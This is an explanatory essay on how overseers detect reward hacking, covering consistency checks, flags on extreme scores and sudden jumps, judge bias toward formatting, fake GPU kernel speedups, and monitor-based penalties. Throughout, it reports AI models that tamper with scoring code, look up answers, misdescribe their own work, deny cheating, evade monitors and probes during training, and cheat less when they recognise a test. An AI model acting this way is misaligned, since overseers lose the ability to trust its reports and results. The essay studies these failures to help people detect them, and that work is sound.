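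Forecasts of 30% for winning and 60% for reaching the final would pass this check but still be badly wrong if the team's real chances were 5% and 10%.

Fluri and colleagues first tried the method on Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program that scores positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). They compared its scores for pairs of positions that should have equal value. For example, a position's value should stay the same after a player makes the only legal move, or after the board is rotated if there are no pawns and castling is impossible.

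| Change to the position | Positions tested | Score moved by more than 0.1 | Score moved by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Playing the program's recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

The top row isn't directly comparable with the others because it uses artificial positions and records the largest change among seven rotations and reflections. Still, 0.09% of 200,000 is about 180 positions, and in each of them at least one score must have been wrong by more than 0.25. In a position from a real master-level game, the program rated its winning chances at 68%, but the figure fell to zero after its own recommended move, a blunder that let the opponent force checkmate.

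Eight times as much search made Leela stronger and cut the number of these failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6, but did not eliminate them. When the researchers used a search program to look for failures instead of sampling positions at random, they found up to nine times as many. Like KataGo, Leela was very reliable on average but much less reliable when someone looked for its mistakes.

The language models of 2023 did much worse. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 predicted that some sporting records would get worse from one year to the next, which is impossible for a record. In bail decisions, GPT-3.5-turbo was sometimes more willing to release a suspect who had committed more crimes. These old results are weak evidence about current models, but the method doesn't depend on how capable the model is.

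A follow-up paper, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2024), measures inconsistency by the guaranteed profit from bets like those above. More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate once the events were decided. An overseer could therefore use consistency as an early sign of accuracy, at least for models not trained to be consistent.

Training on consistency would weaken that link, because there are easy ways to be consistent and wrong. A chess program that scored every position as a draw would pass all four of Leela's tests. A forecaster that worked out every probability from one outdated ranking of teams could also avoid contradictions. The training run described earlier, which rewarded a policy for agreeing with its own majority answer, failed this way.

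Consistency checks can also test evaluators. If a judge changes its score when only an answer's format changes, it must be wrong about at least one version. But a judge that gives steady scores may be making the same mistake every time.

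## Flags on extreme scores and sudden jumps

Few answers come with a formal proof, and an answer's consequences may take years to appear. Overseers can examine only a small share of a policy's answers closely, so they need signs to help them choose which ones. Five signs are common, and each can have a cause other than exploitation.

| Flag | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|
| A score far above the references | A real breakthrough, or a poor reference |
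| A sudden jump during training | The policy has learned a useful skill or the required answer format |
| One run unlike its siblings | That run happened to find a better method |
| A result beyond a physical limit | The limit assumes a method that someone has improved on |
| Two measures that part | The second measure is too strict or too noisy |

Some flags are easy to automate. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) gives rules for agents in games and simulations. One rule flags any score that exceeds the upper quartile by more than three times the distance between the quartiles. If the middle half of runs score between 40 and 50, it flags anything above 80. Another rule flags odd reward patterns, such as changes of more than three standard deviations. Its threshold is the 90th percentile of the training episodes, so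 it would flag a tenth of those episodes even if no agent had cheated.

Sudden jumps have been a known warning sign for some years. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt reported in 2022 that as simulated agents became more capable, some switched abruptly to behaviour that raised the given reward and sharply lowered the true one. But exploitation can also grow slowly. In the rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the share of new credit that was undeserved rose over hundreds of training steps, and a rule that flags jumps would probably have missed it.

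### A jump at step 400

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an investigation that began with a strange training curve. Su was testing four reward mixes on four models, in 16 runs. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference answer and gave a reward of 1 if it judged the answer correct.

Su tracked progress on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that no run trained on. For about 400 steps, GPT-4o, which was also the judge in training, marked roughly 5% of this run's SimpleQA answers correct. Over the next few hundred steps, that figure rose to about 95%, and the run's HotpotQA score rose from about 30% to about 95%. The other 15 runs showed nothing similar.

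The 95% figure is the peak of the training curve. For the detailed checks, Su used end-of-training answers to a fixed set of 150 SimpleQA questions. GPT-4o judged 47 of these answers (31.3%) correct, and Su doesn't explain why this figure is so far below the peak. Only 6.7% of the answers contained the reference answer or its main words, and about 40 of the 47 that GPT-4o accepted lacked the reference.

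Word matching is a crude test because it can miss a correct answer that is phrased differently or credit a wrong answer that mentions the reference. But for the starting model, the same test found the reference in 8.0% of answers, and GPT-4o judged 5.3% of answers correct. By this measure, the policy had learned no new facts.

Su next checked whether the judge had been erratic. In five more rounds of grading, GPT-4o accepted between 32.0% and 34.0% of the answers, and 95% to 97% of the verdicts never changed. Random noise therefore couldn't explain the result, though a consistent bias could.

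The answers were distinctively formatted, with headings, bullet points and bold text. On HotpotQA, 59% had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had an invented section of "key context", compared with at most 13%. To test whether layout affected the judge, Su had GPT-4o and then GPT-5 reformat the answers without changing their content, and GPT-4o graded the results.

| SimpleQA answers from | Original | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by GPT-5 |
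|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Run with mixed rewards | 4.7% | 16.7% | 22.0% |
| The suspect run | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |

Reformatting the answers of the two ordinary models more than tripled their scores, which exposed the judge's bias toward layout. GPT-5's reformatting hardly changed the suspect run's score, as expected if its answers already had the layout the judge favoured. GPT-4o's reformatting added 10 points, which fits that explanation less well. The reformatted ordinary answers also stayed well below 31.3%, so the invented context may have helped too. Two more direct tests would have been to remove the formatting from the suspect answers and to search the reformatted answers for the reference, in case the reformatting model had corrected some of them.

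Su replaced the judge's long instructions with a five-line prompt to check whether the answer means the same as the reference. Across many later runs, the exploit didn't return. It had appeared in only one run of 16, though, so a few clean runs would prove little. At that rate, the chance of seeing no exploit is 36% in 16 more runs and about 4% in 50.

### Programs that run impossibly fast

Su had to work out what the judge was rewarding. When the score is a program's speed, hardware sets a limit that an overseer can calculate in advance. KernelBench is a benchmark in which models write kernels, small programs that perform one operation on a graphics processor. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* works out the limit for multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns on an Nvidia H100 chip:

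- Arithmetic: 2 × 4,096³ is about 137 billion operations. At 990 trillion per second, they take at least 0.138 milliseconds.
- Memory: moving about 96 megabytes at 3.35 terabytes per second takes at least 0.029 milliseconds.

The kernel has to do both, so the larger figure is its minimum runtime. If a kernel appears to finish in 0.05 milliseconds, either it didn't do the work or the timing is wrong.

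This flag very rarely gives false alarms. One could occur because the operation count assumes the standard way of multiplying matrices, and methods with fewer operations exist. Some early KernelBench tasks also had outputs that were always the same, so a program could correctly return a constant. More importantly, the flag misses any exploit that stays within the limit. If a legitimate kernel takes 0.5 milliseconds, a fake that appears to take 0.2 would score higher without crossing the limit. The lab therefore recommends inspecting every high-scoring kernel, and reports that new exploits keep appearing after it fixes the known ones. Some skip the computation and return an answer already in memory, while others interfere with the timing.

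In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its "AI CUDA Engineer" produced kernels that ran up to 10 to 100 times faster than the standard versions, as the newsletter Import AI (2025) reported. Users soon examined the kernels, and one measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*. Sakana acknowledged that its system had bypassed the correctness check in some cases. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* quotes a statement in which the company apologised and said it had strengthened its tests.

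The problem also appeared outside Sakana's own tests. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) describes kernels that passed KernelBench's checks with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. Because developers keep the fastest of many kernels, even a rare exploit of this size is likely to be selected. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reuses Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels and addresses this problem with a manual check. For each problem, a reviewer inspects the fastest kernel that passed, rejects it if it exploits the test, and then inspects the next fastest.

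### Why a higher bar removed exploits

General Software Optimization (GSO), another benchmark of code speed, shows a different pattern. Models try to speed up real software, and a patch succeeds if the software still passes its correctness tests and gains at least 95% of a human expert's speedup.

GSO used GPT-5 to audit the models' patches against the expert's patch, the tests and a rubric that separates improvement from gaming. GPT-5 judged each patch several times, and the majority verdict counted. Its developers tuned the system by checking hundreds of flagged patches by hand. On average, about 30% of attempts were exploits, and 18% of attempts were exploits that passed the correctness tests. Some patches worked only for the kinds of input the tests used, some removed features that the tests didn't cover, and some tampered with the test environment.

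The rate was between 1% and 5% at the usual bar of 95% of the expert's speedup, and it fell when the developers demanded larger speedups. This drop seems to contradict the warning that higher scores deserve more suspicion, but that warning was based on evaluators with rare, very large errors.

What matters is how much an exploit can gain compared with good work. Most of the exploits on GSO were crude tricks that got past the correctness tests but didn't speed up the software as much as an expert could. Sakana's system, by contrast, could skip the check for correctness, so its fake speedups could exceed anything an honest kernel could achieve. The 95% bar also sits at about the expert's level, where plenty of honest patches land. Here is an invented example in which both patterns occur:

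| Patches that | Honest | Exploits | Share that are exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the correctness tests | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Also reach 95% of the expert's speedup | 40 | 4 | 9% |
| Also reach 20 times the expert's speedup | 0 | 2 | 100% |

Setting the score threshold at the expert's level removes most of the exploits, but a much higher threshold removes all the legitimate patches and leaves only the few exploits that broke the measurement.

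GSO's hack rate is also a share of all attempts, so it can only fall as the bar rises. If a model clears the bar in 20% of its attempts, and uses an exploit to do so in 4% of all attempts, a fifth of its successes are exploits. Removing the exploits moved OpenAI's o3 from second place to sixth on the leaderboard, and Kimi K2 from fifth to tenth.

### What two flags missed

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, used two flags on the same runs and compared what they caught. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that changed the scoring code, found the answer the scorer would check against, or otherwise avoided the task. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, METR looked for unusually high scores and inspected those runs by hand. On HCAST, a set of mostly software tasks, no score can exceed 1, so a successful exploit looks like an ordinary pass. For those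 tasks, METR asked another model to read the records and report suspected cheating.

Both flags had very high false-positive rates, so METR used them only to choose runs for people to review. It also tried both on RE-Bench runs by an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where they caught the same two exploits. The monitoring model alone caught two more, and the score flag alone caught one more.

The score flag found three exploits and the monitor found four, with two in common. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate animal populations. If the flags worked independently, the same method gives an estimate of 3 × 4 / 2 = 6 exploits in total, one more than METR knew about. The counts are tiny, and both flags would probably miss a subtle exploit with an ordinary score, so the true total could be higher.

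Flagging high scores also catches only successful exploits. For three groups of tasks in which the flag had caught o3, METR read every run and found far more attempts than the flag had, because many of them had failed. On one task, o3 eventually tried to exploit the scoring in every run. Across HCAST, METR found exploitation in only 0.7% of runs. Exploitation may have been more common on RE-Bench because o3 could see the whole scoring function there.

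An easy way to follow up a flag is to ask the model about its behavior. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans matched the user's intention, and all ten answers were no. This check may be becoming less useful, since *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a UK government test cheated on cybersecurity tasks and most would not admit it when asked.

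### How to count a flagged run

An overseer who confirms an exploit still has to decide how it should affect the model's score. METR (2026) faced this decision with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it caught cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

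| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as failures assumes that the model couldn't have done the work legitimately, which is often wrong.

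A study from Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, suggests that counting every success with a looked-up answer as a failure can greatly understate a model's ability. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain used a model to audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks come from bugs that programmers have already fixed. In 63% of its successes, Opus had looked up the known fix. Counting those successes as failures would cut its score from 87.1% to about 32%. When Jain removed the code's history and restricted internet access, Opus scored 73.0%, so it could apparently solve most of the problems whose answers it had looked up.

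The 14-point gap between the open and sealed tests estimates how much the shortcut added to the model's score, while the 63% measures how often the model took it. The gap could overstate the shortcut's effect, because sealing the test may also have blocked some legitimate research. On the sealed test, an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, lost less than a point, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 lost 20.7 points.

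*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses the same approach during optimization. Its agents improve code against a measure that takes little compute, and the researchers also score the code on realistic tasks that the agents can't see.

### A stress test for scores

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, turn Su's reformatting idea into a general test. For each answer, they create five versions with a different layout and the same content, and five with different wording and the same layout. Automatic checks discard versions whose meaning has drifted. A judge then scores every version, which gives

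G = Δ_format / (Δ_format + Δ_content + ε)

where Δ_format is the average number of points lost when the layout changes, Δ_content is the average lost when the wording changes, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose an answer scores 8, its reformatted versions average 6.5 and its reworded versions average 7.5. The losses are 1.5 and 0.5, so G is 0.75. The test flags the answer if G exceeds a threshold that the researchers set using labelled examples.

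The full detector also checks for falling agreement between the judge and human raters, and for correct answers reached by invalid reasoning. The test used 1,200 labelled examples from Llama 3 models trained to summarize, follow instructions, refuse unsafe requests and answer long questions. Precision, the share of flagged answers that human raters also called exploits, was 74.2%. Recall, the share of exploits that the detector flagged, was 78.6%. It wrongly flagged 6.2% of answers that were not exploits. In training runs with ten checkpoints, it typically flagged a problem three checkpoints before raters noticed a decline in quality.

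These figures warrant caution. The overall precision and recall equal those of the best of the eight task-judge combinations, while the averages across all eight are about 72% and 76%. In a published example, Δ_format is 0.31 and Δ_content is −0.12, which makes G about 1.6, although G is supposed to lie between 0 and 1. For simulated agents, the paper reports 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall on 2,156 episodes, exactly the figures Shihab and colleagues had reported a year earlier for a different set of six detectors.

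The formula itself also has a weakness. Rewording an answer shouldn't change its quality, so a good judge's scores would barely move with either kind of change, and G would be the ratio of two very small numbers. A high G is then better evidence about the judge than about the answer. If a judge gives higher scores to answers with bullet points, removing them will lower an answer's score whether the answer is correct or wrong.

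### How common exploits are

Even when a detector is reliable, most of its flags can be wrong if exploits are rare. Suppose a policy has beaten the reference 1,000 times, and a detector flags 80% of exploits and 5% of honest answers. If fewer than about 6% of those wins are exploits, most of the flagged answers will be honest.

| | If 2% of wins are exploits | If 30% of wins are exploits |
|---|---|---|
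| Exploits | 20 | 300 |
| Exploits flagged | 16 | 240 |
| Honest answers flagged | 49 | 35 |
| Total flagged | 65 | 275 |
| Share of flagged answers that are exploits | 25% | 87% |
| Exploits among the unflagged answers | 4 of 935 | 60 of 725 |

In the first case, an overseer who rejected every flagged answer would discard three honest answers for each exploit. In the second, most rejections would be correct, but one in twelve accepted answers would still be an exploit.

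The stress test's precision of 74.2% likewise depends on the share of exploits in its test data, which was 17.1%. If that share were only 2%, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, about one flag in five would be right.

Overseers rarely know the base rate of cheating, and estimates vary widely. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) lists two earlier audits of AI performance on cybersecurity tasks. One found cheating in 0.3% of logs and the other in 3.4% of successful attempts. Kouremetis audited 1,518 attempts by 22 frontier models and found cheating in 37.1% of successes when the instructions didn't forbid it. The audits covered different models and setups, so all three figures could be right.

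The number of flags can help an overseer estimate the base rate of exploits. If p is the share of wins that are exploits, the flag in the example marks a share 0.8p + 0.05(1 − p) of all wins. If it marks 65 of 1,000 wins, solving for p gives 2%. But if the flag's false-alarm rate were really 6.5%, a policy with no exploits would also produce 65 flags. When exploits are rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can account for the entire estimate.

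A second check helps a great deal if its errors are unrelated to the first one's. In the 2% case, a second flag with the same error rates would mark about 13 of the 16 exploits and only two or three of the 49 honest answers, so about 84% of the answers it marked would be exploits. Su's search for the reference answer was this kind of check, because it didn't rely on the shape of the training curve or GPT-4o's judgment.

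A flag on extreme scores catches exploits, but its false alarms fall on the very best honest answers. Automatic rejection would therefore discard real breakthroughs first, so people need to examine flagged answers before deciding whether to reject them.

### When a flag becomes a penalty

A developer might also subtract points from every flagged answer during training. This rewards the policy for avoiding the flag, which it can do by behaving honestly or by cheating less visibly. METR warned in 2025 that penalties could teach the latter.

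Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested this on Qwen3-4B. Their main task was programming, with a loophole that let the policy replace the tests that graded it. One monitor was a much larger language model that read the code, and the other was a probe that read the policy's internal activity. The researchers repeated each experiment ten times, and in most runs the policy still learned to cheat despite the penalty.

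The policies evaded both monitors. Under the language-model monitor, the share of exploits followed by a written explanation rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labelled test results rose from 5% to 21%. Under the probe, the policies first found exploits the probe already tended to miss. Later, their internal activity shifted so that the probe gave low scores to exploits it would have caught before.

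A monitor's accuracy before training did not reliably predict how well it would hold up. Wong and colleagues built artificial monitors by taking the true labels and flipping some at random. Those with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate. A policy can learn to exploit the pattern in a real monitor's mistakes, but not random mistakes.

The rewards show why this matters. A program that passed the tests earned 3.5 points, one that only compiled earned 0.5, and a flag cost 3. An honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time. With a randomly erring monitor of 90% accuracy, the average rewards were

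cheating: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.35 × 3.5 + 0.65 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honest work earned a higher reward than cheating. But if a policy learned to write exploits that the monitor caught only half the time, cheating would earn an average reward of 3.5 − 0.5 × 3 = 2.0, and further training would favour it.

Stronger penalties suppressed cheating more, but they also increased the incentive to evade the monitor. With the heaviest graduated penalty, 40% of runs deteriorated until the policies gave only wrong answers. Light penalties didn't stop the cheating. Other monitors offered limited protection, since policies that had learned to fool one language model also fooled three that weren't used in training. Accuracy fell by 43% for the training monitor and by 30% to 34% for the others.

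Dropping flagged answers from training, rather than penalising them, stopped policies from shifting their internal activity to evade the probe, though they could still use exploits the probe already missed. More capable language models were harder to fool. Without a monitor, every run cheated on the hard problems and 60% did on the easy ones, probably because honest attempts succeeded more often on easy problems.

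Wong and colleagues then combined several of these changes in two other tasks. In a medical chat task, the policy could gain reward by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. An improved language-model monitor reduced this to the level of a policy trained without the loophole, with no measured loss of performance. In a biography-writing task, the improved monitor sharply reduced invented facts, but the improved probe helped only a little. The researchers conclude that no method fully prevented reward hacking without some loss of performance. These results all come from one small model that answered without written reasoning.

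A policy could evade a penalty on extreme scores even more easily, by exploiting the evaluator just enough to stay below the threshold. METR suggests using flags to repair the evaluator instead, as Su did by replacing the judge's prompt. The repaired evaluator no longer rewards the exploit, so the policy gains nothing by hiding it.

### Why low cheating rates may not carry over to use

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the safety company Gray Swan tested AI agents in 25 scenarios that offered shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, but a low rate could mean that a model seldom cheats, or only that it seldom cheats when it recognises a test.

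An experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 makes the second possibility hard to dismiss. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task's instructions, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

Fable 5.2 also almost never cheated in most of peralice's other test environments. But it exploited the scoring of an ordinary programming task not designed as a trap. A grader also flagged some of its other answers, and those flags looked like false alarms at first because the model had misdescribed its own code. A reviewer who read only the model's explanation would have wrongly cleared those answers. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

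*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites a benchmark on which models that didn't cheat on standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions. A low cheating rate on easy tests may therefore not hold for the difficult work that people most want to delegate. Tests can also overestimate cheating, since a scenario built to tempt a model offers more chances to cheat than most ordinary work does.

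METR finds GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious cheating partly reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI could also detect more serious misbehaviour. If later models showed much less of it, METR might worry more, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. METR adds that an ordinary test before release can't settle whether they have, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. OpenAI had to approve METR's post, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

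Records of everyday use avoid some of these problems. Rogero describes an audit by the research group Transluce, which searched real coding sessions for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Both were common, and nearly 2% of sessions contained a severe case. But real sessions rarely come with an answer key, so that figure may include false alarms and omit cases the auditor missed.
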